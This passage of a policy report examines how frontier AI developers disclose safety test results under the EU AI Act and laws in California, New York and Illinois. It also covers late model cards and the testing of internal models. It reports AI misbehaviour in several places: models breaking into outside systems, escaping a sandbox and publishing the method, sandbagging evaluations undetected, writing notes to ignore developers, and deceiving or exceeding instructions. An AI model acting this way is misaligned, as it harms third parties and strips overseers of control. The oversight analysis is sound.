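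In early December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could open that month, though a decision might be delayed until January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

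Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that some lawyers doubt the AI Act applies, arguing that its research exemption covers the testing in which the incidents began. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market. On a plain reading, this exclusion covers a dangerous-capability evaluation of an unreleased model.

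The Commission could point to the code, which calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on the market, and cites the act's recitals in support. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. The Commission could also argue that the exemption stopped covering the tests when the agents reached real companies, because Article 2 does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". Neither developer appears to have planned that, however.

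Even if the lawyers are right, a company that later sells the model would still have to give the AI Office a Model Report with the relevant test results. The exemption would matter most for a model that never goes on the market, because the AI Office might have no right to see its results.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires the same kind of transparency report as California's SB 53. The two laws differ in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes their requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which gives New York a better argument against a vague framework than California has.

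New York's new oversight office, part of its Department of Financial Services, may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which could specify what a summary of test results must include. Developers will send the office confidential summaries of risks from internal use, which it can share with other government bodies. Lawmakers removed a requirement for outside auditors before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

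Illinois SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires independent safety audits of frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to do so. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements for frameworks and audits begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with other laws' reliance on documents that developers write themselves.

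Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

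The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also receives a redacted copy, so the auditor, whom the developer pays, may see evidence that the state does not.

The term "safety audit" overstates what the auditor has to do, which is to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements. Those requirements include following the developer's own framework and not misleading the public. An auditor could find that Heron 2's maker had skipped a promised test, or that its public summary gave a false impression of the results. But the auditor does not have to repeat the tests or decide whether 14 out of 20 should have counted as crossing the threshold. An audit will also add little if the framework says only that the company "aims to" test thoroughly.

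### Who receives what

| Law | The public | The regulator | An independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results by the time of release | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | No audit required |
| EU AI Act, for companies following the code (enforceable since August 2026) | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The unredacted framework and the full Model Report, including test results | No compliance audit required, but independent evaluators must test some models |
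| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, but with a framework that goes into "detail" | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | No audit required |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit report | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and the redacted audit report | All materials reasonably necessary for a yearly audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |

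## When were released models tested without timely publication?

Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company could usually release a model weeks before publishing its test results without breaking any rule. OpenAI and Google both did this in 2025. Disputes over missing results have continued since the law took effect.

When customers can't find a new model's test results, the company may have skipped the tests, run them and kept the results to itself, or run them and not finished writing them up. These cases need different remedies, because a publication deadline would speed up a late report but can't produce results if the company never ran the tests.

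A late report is easy to recognize once it is published, especially if the company states that it ran the tests before the release. When no report appears, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company skipped the tests or withheld the results.

In the table below, the publication lag starts on the first day any customer could use the model, even if only a small group had access.

| Model | First available to customers | First safety document | Publication lag | What the evidence supports |
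|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 (Pro subscribers) | February 25, 2025 | 23 days | Tested, reported late |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 ("experimental") | April 16, 2025, with details on April 28 | 22 days, or 34 for the details | Tested, reported late |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card | No card | Unclear whether OpenAI ran dangerous-capability tests |
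| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 days | On time |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | 0 days | On time |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 20, 2025, or earlier | Up to seven weeks | Reported late, date of tests unclear |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1, 2025 | August 1, 2025 | 0 days | On time |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 0 days | On time |
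| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (selected defenders) | October 13, 2026, or earlier | At most 13 days | On time or slightly late |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 (selected defenders) | No separate card in Google's index on November 23 | At least 26 days, unless Google published elsewhere | Possibly late |

These cases can't show how often companies publish late, because journalists and campaigners picked out most of the late ones. Google DeepMind's index of model cards can also make a lag look longer than it was, because it gives the date the company published or last updated each card. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, which would suggest a lag of 94 days.

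### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free on March 25, 2025, and published nothing about safety testing that day, according to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". Six days later, Fortune reported Google's statement that it had tested the model before releasing it and that a card was coming.

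These explanations don't fit together well. Google wasn't late if experimental releases need no card, but if it was already preparing one, the experimental label was at most a reason to take longer.

The White House commitments, which Google had signed, make no exception for models labelled "experimental". They cover significant public releases of models more powerful than the industry frontier. Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the commitments very likely covered it. But they set no deadline, and Google did not promise in its own framework to publish results at all. Google therefore had a reasonable case when it denied breaking its commitments.

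A model labeled experimental can also go without a model card. Google's index has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and according to a footnote, Google DeepMind released that model only as experimental.

On April 16, Google released a "Preview" version with a six-page model card. PauseAI describes this version as essentially the same model. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

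Google added the details on April 28, in a 17-page version. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what developers report, counted eight pages on severe risks, two on ordinary safety tests, and half a page on outside evaluations. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. People outside Google had good reason to want that finding sooner, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to Google's card for Deep Think.

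In August, Fortune (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Their case on lateness is weaker than these accusations suggest, because companies agreed in paragraph I to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which Google says it did, but the commitments set no date for publishing the results. Even PauseAI claimed only that the late model card violated the "spirit" of that paragraph.

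PauseAI's other complaint, about outside testing, is stronger. In paragraph VIII, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google's first card did not mention outside testers, and its second mentioned them without naming them. Google also didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It eventually told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and other outside experts, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode, but that the institute had received it only after the March 25 release.

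The published results show that Google tested the model, but the only evidence that it ran its own tests before March 25 is Google's statement.

### Deep research and the unfinished report

OpenAI had a somewhat better explanation for the delay with deep research, a tool that browses the web for up to half an hour and then writes a report. *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, reported that the tool scored 26.6% on a hard test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of the company's next-best model. OpenAI did not publish a system card at launch, although Pro subscribers could immediately run up to 100 queries a month.

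Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was disappointed that there was no card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming" (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses). Mowshowitz, who quoted Brundage in *We're in Deep Research*, thought the release went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments.

The day after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the announcement, saying it had run Preparedness evaluations on the underlying model, an early version of o3, and rated it "Medium" risk. OpenAI said it would publish a system card when it gave access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Customers therefore didn't see the evidence for the rating until 23 days after the launch.

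OpenAI kept this promise by publishing the card on February 25, the same day it opened the tool to Plus subscribers. It had already extended access to Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area on February 5, but the promise covered only the expansion to Plus.

In the card, OpenAI said that its testing had revealed ways to improve its methods, and that it had used the time before the wider release to investigate some risks further. That is a good reason to update a report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI held back the results it already had. OpenAI wrote that it had run a final round of evaluations before the launch. If those results were good enough to justify selling the tool, OpenAI could have published them with a note that more were coming.

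Pro subscribers could have used some of the information in the card. Deep research reads web pages, which may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it. After OpenAI added protections, one type of attack still worked in 1 of 38 tests involving images. An outside tester also used the tool to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI tested deep research before releasing it, because the company said so on February 3, more than three weeks before it published the results. But the system card may also include results from the extra testing after launch, so it doesn't show exactly what OpenAI knew on February 2.

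### GPT-4.1 and the frontier

OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 models on April 14, 2025, without a system card. Spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said the company would not publish a separate one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

GPT-4.1 was clearly beyond the frontier of July 2023, so this explanation fits the White House commitments only if they refer to the frontier on the day of release. If they do, OpenAI has a good case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had been out for almost three weeks when GPT-4.1 was released.

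OpenAI's policies don't make clear whether it had to publish safety evaluation results for GPT-4.1, because it released the model as one version of its Preparedness Framework was replacing another. In the beta version, OpenAI did not promise to publish results. It described o3 and o4-mini, which it released two days after GPT-4.1, as its first launch under version 2.

Even version 2 might not have required a card. When OpenAI announced that version, it promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", which would exclude GPT-4.1 if Amdo was right. The framework refers to "major deployments", which is less helpful to OpenAI because a deployment can be major when many people will use the model, even if another model is more capable.

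There was also a practical reason to publish a system card for GPT-4.1. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time. GPT-4o had a system card, so developers who switched were leaving a model with published safety results for one that was better at coding but had none. A card need not have taken much work, either. For GPT-5, OpenAI put its evaluations of the smaller models in an appendix to the main card.

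Some results appeared in May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23, worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini, on StrongReject, a test of how well models resist attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers. It scored much better, 0.96, on tricks collected from people.

These scores measure how well the model resists harmful requests, not how much harm it could do if it complied. OpenAI may have run dangerous-capability evaluations on GPT-4.1 and withheld the results, or it may have decided that the model didn't need the evaluations. Amdo's statement is consistent with both possibilities, because it was only about the card.

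### Limited releases and upgrades

In 2026, Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders its strongest models first, through its Fairwind Program. Early access makes it harder to decide when a report is late. The White House commitments apply only to public releases, so they did not require a report on Gemini 4 Argon while only selected defenders could use it. Under SB 53, however, a report may be due as soon as the defenders start using the model for their own work.

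Google last updated Argon's card on October 13, so it published the first version no more than 13 days after the limited release, and possibly on the same day. The long safety report that Google published that month has a section on the Fairwind Program. Even a 13-day lag would be easier to defend than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, because anyone could use that model from the first day.

Carbon is a harder case for Google. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on October 28 in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, calling it Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. Franzen reported that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it first, and that Google wanted to collect feedback and improve its guardrails before a broad release. Kavukcuoglu announced that release on November 10. Google's index still had no separate card for Carbon 13 days later.

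Argon's card is unlikely to include Carbon's own results, because Google last updated it 15 days before announcing Carbon. Google could argue that the card still covers Carbon because Carbon is a version of Argon. The card can show how dangerous Argon was, but customers would have to trust Google that the improvements in Carbon made no important difference. Google emphasized cybersecurity when it announced those improvements, and better performance in that area can also mean greater danger.

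Other companies and Google itself have promptly published results for model upgrades. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to an existing card. Google issued a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, an upgrade of Gemini 3 Pro, in the month it released the model.

Deep Think is the best example of how a company can publish what it knows on the day of release and say what is missing. Google published the model card while the CBRN assessment was unfinished, but still gave results for all four risk areas it then tracked. For instance, the model solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness, which test how well a model understands its own circumstances.

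Most of the explanations would be harder to defend under SB 53 than they were under the White House commitments:

| Explanation | Under the White House commitments | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The release is experimental (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | No exception for this, but no deadline either | No exception for this, and the report is due by release |
| The model is not at the frontier (GPT-4.1) | Works if "current" means the day of release | Works only if training used no more than 10²⁶ operations |
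| An earlier card covers it (possibly Carbon) | Works only if the upgrade is not a "new significant" model | Works only if the upgrade is neither a new model nor "substantially modified" |
| The report is unfinished (deep research) | Works, because there is no deadline | Does not work |

Outsiders would still struggle to check two of these explanations. They may not know how much computing power a company used to train a model, and each company decides for itself what counts as a substantial modification.

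### Cases that are still unclear

None of these cases proves that a company released a model without testing it. The clearest examples of skipped tests are those that companies disclosed themselves. Google, for example, disclosed that it chose not to repeat its full evaluations on the final version of Gemini 3 Pro.

Grok 4's late model card leaves open whether the model was tested without timely publication. xAI released the model in July 2025. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated on August 20 and may have first appeared a little earlier. It describes xAI's commitment to evaluating its models and adding safeguards, and names malicious use and loss of control as the two main types of risk.

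xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, so it had promised to assess the model before deploying it. If it ran the tests in June, it kept that promise and was only late in reporting the results. If it ran them in August, people had been using an untested model for weeks, which would be far more serious. Companies could remove this doubt by giving the date of each test as well as the date of the card.

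The Midas Project alleged in a complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and had not done so for its Astra releases. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint on September 14 in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI has a system card for GPT-6 Astra, so if the complaint is correct, the company published only some of its risk reporting.

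The reason for the gap could affect which rule OpenAI broke, if it broke one. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of Astra but left out the results, it may have failed to publish a summary that SB 53 requires. If it never made the assessment, it had no results to summarize, but it may have failed to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework, which covers that risk. OpenAI might also argue that other tests in the card already addressed the risk. Astra's customers have only what OpenAI publishes, but in a lawsuit California's attorney general could seek the internal records that would settle the matter.

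## What is disclosed about models used only inside the company?

Because people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, they noticed that the models had come out without safety reports. If a company gives a model only to its own staff, outsiders may not know that the model exists, let alone that anyone has tested it.

Most promises to publish take effect when a company releases a model. When a rule also covers internal models, either the company judges whether the rule applies, as with Anthropic's 30-day rule, or officials receive the information in confidence, as in California.

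Yet a model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Once OpenAI moves a model from isolated research to everyday staff use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI described this step as a major change in risk.

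### Decisions nobody has to announce

Imagine that Heron 2's maker trains a successor, Heron 3, which its engineers start using in March. The company could make any of these decisions without telling the public:

| Decision about Heron 3 | What happens inside the company | How outsiders might eventually find out |
|---|---|---|
| It is not significantly more capable than Heron 2 | Nobody writes a separate public analysis | The company sells a later version that scores far higher |
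| It is too similar to an earlier version to need a new assessment | Testers skip the full evaluation | A later model card mentions the skipped tests |
| It remains below the threshold for cyberattacks | Engineers use it with ordinary protections | It causes an incident, or a later card includes the scores |
| It will not go on sale | Nobody writes a system card, though engineers may keep using the model | An employee talks to a journalist |

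Each decision could be correct, but a mistake in one can hide a mistake in another. If staff wrongly judge Heron 3 too similar to Heron 2 to test, they will have no results to show that it has crossed a threshold. If they then give it weaker protections because it is officially below the threshold, they are less likely to notice when it misbehaves.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. The public learned of this misjudgment only because the model harmed another company. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios.

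A finding that a model is below a threshold also depends on the quality of the tests behind it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing. This happened when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found that it generally respected safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Still, once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it for abilities that the company missed, which they can't do with Heron 3.

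### Astra: disclosed within a day, explained within a month

OpenAI publicized Astra's mathematical abilities before it disclosed that the model might have "critical" hacking capabilities. On August 2, 2026, it announced that the unreleased model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems at a cost of about $2,000 per proof, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).

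Five days later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had run the relevant tests over "the past few days" and reached this conclusion "last night", on August 6, though it later dated the determination to August 7. Either way, the public learned of it within about a day, far sooner than customers learned about the testing of deep research or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

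OpenAI said it disclosed the finding to be transparent with the public and with safety and security experts about a "potential shift in capabilities". It probably had other reasons too. After the mathematics announcement, people were expecting Astra, so OpenAI would have had to explain a delay. The Hugging Face incident had drawn attention to its unreleased models, and OpenAI took care to add that Astra was not involved. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model, so the finding would not have stayed within the company for long.

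OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards during development but did not clearly require the announcement. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company told a journalist about the finding before it told the public, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

The August 7 post defined the Critical threshold and listed the new precautions but gave no test scores, so readers could not judge whether OpenAI's concern was justified.

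OpenAI published much of the evidence on September 1, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page file.

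Even in this unusually open case, OpenAI saved part of the evidence for the system card, which it published when it released Astra on September 3. If OpenAI had abandoned Astra in August, its promise to share more in the system card would have lapsed.

The public also learned about related decisions after OpenAI had made them. On August 18, the company disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused development over safety concerns before. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on September 1 it wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its systems. These statements can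 both be true, since a company can have several reasons for a safeguard, but outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: disclosed by the press

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Journal, added that OpenAI had intended to offer the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

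OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Because OpenAI withheld the model, it lacked the usual reasons to publish, with no customers to inform and no launch to attach a system card to. In its framework, OpenAI promises to disclose its reasoning when it decides to deploy a model, but not when it decides to withhold one.

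Jain told the public roughly what was wrong, but not how bad it was. OpenAI had published figures that allowed GPT-6 Astra to be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol did so 56% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Outsiders could have judged whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed OpenAI's standard or failed badly if they had known a similar figure for it and where OpenAI had set that standard.

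The researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news", but wanted independent oversight and "a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

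Altman warned in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The warning was too vague to connect to a particular model or test.

OpenAI has volunteered news about its models' misbehavior as well as their capabilities. Less than two weeks before the Journal's report, it disclosed several cases, including one that involved an unreleased model from the Astra family. It may have planned to explain the GPT-6.1 Astra decision as well, but outsiders cannot know, because no rule set a deadline for doing so.

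### Claude Mythos Preview: disclosed after six weeks of staff use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company limited access to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. In the system card it published that day, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had been able to use an early version since February 24, 42 days earlier.

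Early signs of the model's strength worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behavior before allowing widespread internal use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The review was a formal safety decision made before Anthropic had announced the model, and the public learned of the review only from the system card.

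Anthropic also described in the card a serious event during internal testing. Testers had put an early version of the model in a secured computer environment and told it to try to escape and send a message to a researcher. It succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

In late March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left draft material about the model publicly accessible. The leak revealed the model's existence and some of Anthropic's claims about it, but the detailed test results came later, in the system card.

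Anthropic was more open about Mythos Preview than OpenAI was about GPT-6.1 Astra. It published a long system card for the model, which most people could not use, and included the date internal use began, so readers can calculate the delay before publication. But it published the card when it gave the model to outside organizations. If it had kept the model internal, readers might have had to wait for a later Risk Report, as they did with the unreleased "Model 2" in August.

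Anthropic's current 30-day rule, which starts with a determination, would not necessarily have shortened the wait.

### OpenAI's new internal reviews

In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced several changes that should produce much more written evidence about unreleased models. It has been clearer about who inside the company will see that evidence than about what it will publish.

The most ambitious change concerns safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a safety case for Heron 3, the developer might argue that the model cannot reach the internet during training, and support this with the results of attempts to break out.

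On September 28, the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it wants developers to prepare safety documents before continuing a frontier training run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for those documents. It acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behavior.

In nuclear power, an operator generally has to convince a regulator that its plant is safe. If OpenAI's own staff write a safety case and its own leadership accepts it, the document may improve their decision, but outsiders gain nothing unless they can read it. OpenAI had not finished its framework for these practices and had not yet set rules on who would see the documents.

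OpenAI described a second change on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, the tests before staff use check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replay records of real work in Codex to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI then monitors everything the model does in internal use. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

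This makes giving staff access to a model a formal trigger for evaluation, which is an improvement on testing only before release. GPT-6 Astra went through an early version of this process, in which a poor result on alignment tests could block internal use.

The publication promises that 日本時事新聞 reported cover incidents and the system cards that OpenAI issues at release. If Heron 3's maker adopted the same process, its reviewers could refuse to let engineers use the model, or narrowly approve it, and the company would not have to publish a document about either decision. If the company released Heron 3 a year later, the system card might describe only the final version, which could behave very differently from the one the reviewers saw.

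Google has also extended its internal safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research, but it does not promise to publish the results. Flynn and colleagues announced the change with version 3.0 of the framework in 2025.

### Incidents have deadlines, test results do not

OpenAI's firmest commitment on unreleased models applies when something goes wrong. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure, introduced on September 16, that lets any employee report a suspected case of misbehavior. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, will take longer. Legal duties or security concerns can also delay the release of details.

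OpenAI disclosed six cases that day, the oldest from October 2025, about 11 months earlier. In one case, the unreleased Astra-family model had written instructions to itself, including to ignore messages from its developers, in the summaries it used to keep track of long tasks. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. If OpenAI meets its new deadlines, the public should hear about simple cases in weeks instead of months.

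Under the procedure, OpenAI leans toward disclosing an incident even when it is unsure whether the incident matters. OpenAI has no similar policy for capability tests, where uncertainty can be a reason not to publish. The company would lean toward telling the public if Heron 3 used a stolen password once, but if the model broke into 19 of 20 simulated networks in an authorized test, the company would not have to say anything until it released the model.

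The company still decides what counts as an incident and how long the investigation takes. Employees who want to publish a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. In its November account, OpenAI gave the Safety Advisory Group the final say in disputes about disclosure. The leadership appoints that group, so under this procedure an employee who objects cannot appeal to anyone outside the company.

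OpenAI's account of an incident on September 20 shows how much detail the company can provide. During training on a search task, an agent exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Readers can judge from these figures how well the monitoring worked and how slowly people acted on the warning, but not how close the model was to any capability threshold.

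### Research on internal deployment

The best-known study of this problem is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior. They argue that developers have a strong incentive to keep their best models to themselves, at least for a while, and use them to speed up their own research. Progress could then accelerate inside a company while the public and the government saw only older models.

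They worried in particular that a model with harmful goals could use its role in AI research to pass those goals on to its successors or escape human control. They also worried that a small group of people could use powerful internal models to gain economic or political power without the usual checks. Both dangers would be harder to stop if nobody outside the company knew how capable its models had become.

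The paper proposed that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, set rules on who may use a model and for what, and create a body to oversee these decisions. It also proposed that they share the most important information with governments and other selected outsiders rather than publish everything. A regulator could then learn that Heron 3 had crossed a threshold without the company publishing instructions that might help an attacker.

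On a related point, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model just before release comes too late to prevent some harms. By then, someone could have stolen the model, an employee could have misused it, or it could have acted harmfully by itself.

Events in 2026 support part of this research. The Hugging Face break-in showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, provided evidence that tests before staff use can miss important problems. It reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing evaluations had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again.

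Much less evidence supports the concern about a small group gaining power. The 2026 cases involve models that exceeded their instructions, not executives who used secret models against the public. The lack of public evidence is not very reassuring, though, because executives who used models this way would do so in secret.

### The developers' side

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the July failures, arguing that they "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This means giving a model to more people in stages and fixing problems along the way. That is a good reason to let some employees use a model before customers do, but not a reason to keep the results private. OpenAI did publish an account of the July failures.

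Developers also argue that their protections make internal models safe enough. When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. It cited its August Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Because that report is public, critics can examine it, including its disclosure about the disabled biological weapons filters. If a company based the same argument on a private report, critics would have to take it on trust.

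Security is a stronger reason for delay. Astra found two previously unknown software flaws during testing, and OpenAI had to tell the software's maintainers before it could safely publish the details. But OpenAI could still disclose that Astra had found the flaws, and it did so while it was still reporting them.

Early results can also be wrong, and a company may not want to alarm people about a model that turns out to be harmless. OpenAI addressed this on August 7 by describing its evaluations of Astra as preliminary and writing that it "cannot rule out" the Critical threshold. It confirmed the finding 25 days later. If further tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI could have published those results too.

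The hardest objection to answer is that if every shelved model led to bad publicity, a company might set a lower standard or test less thoroughly to avoid shelving one. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that problem, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company had adopted its incident procedure voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. Chen hoped the procedure would help shape common standards and regulations. Until such rules exist, a company that reports a dangerous internal model may look worse than a competitor that has a similar model and doesn't report it.

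## Can outsiders check what is published, and is withholding justified?

Outsiders can easily check whether a company's published safety document covers the expected topics, and researchers have built scoring systems for doing so. Checking whether the tests were sound or whether the company left out something important is much harder. It usually requires private evidence, which only a few outside organizations have seen.

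### Scoring the documents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scoring system. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover a model's life from the sources of its training data to the number of people who use it. The team asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information itself for six of them, including Anthropic.

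The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. OpenAI's score fell 14 points from 2024, Google's fell six and Anthropic's fell five. But the team rewrote the indicators, which may explain part of the decline.

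Only a few of the points depend on safety evaluations. A company earns one point for evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results at release, and another for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the evaluation. Only five indicators cover risk, so a company could fail all five and still match IBM's score of 95.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report risk evaluations but often say little about their methods and omit details that outsiders would need to reproduce the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If Heron 2's training data had included descriptions of five of the 20 simulated networks, its 14 successes would overstate its ability, and its system card could look complete without this information.

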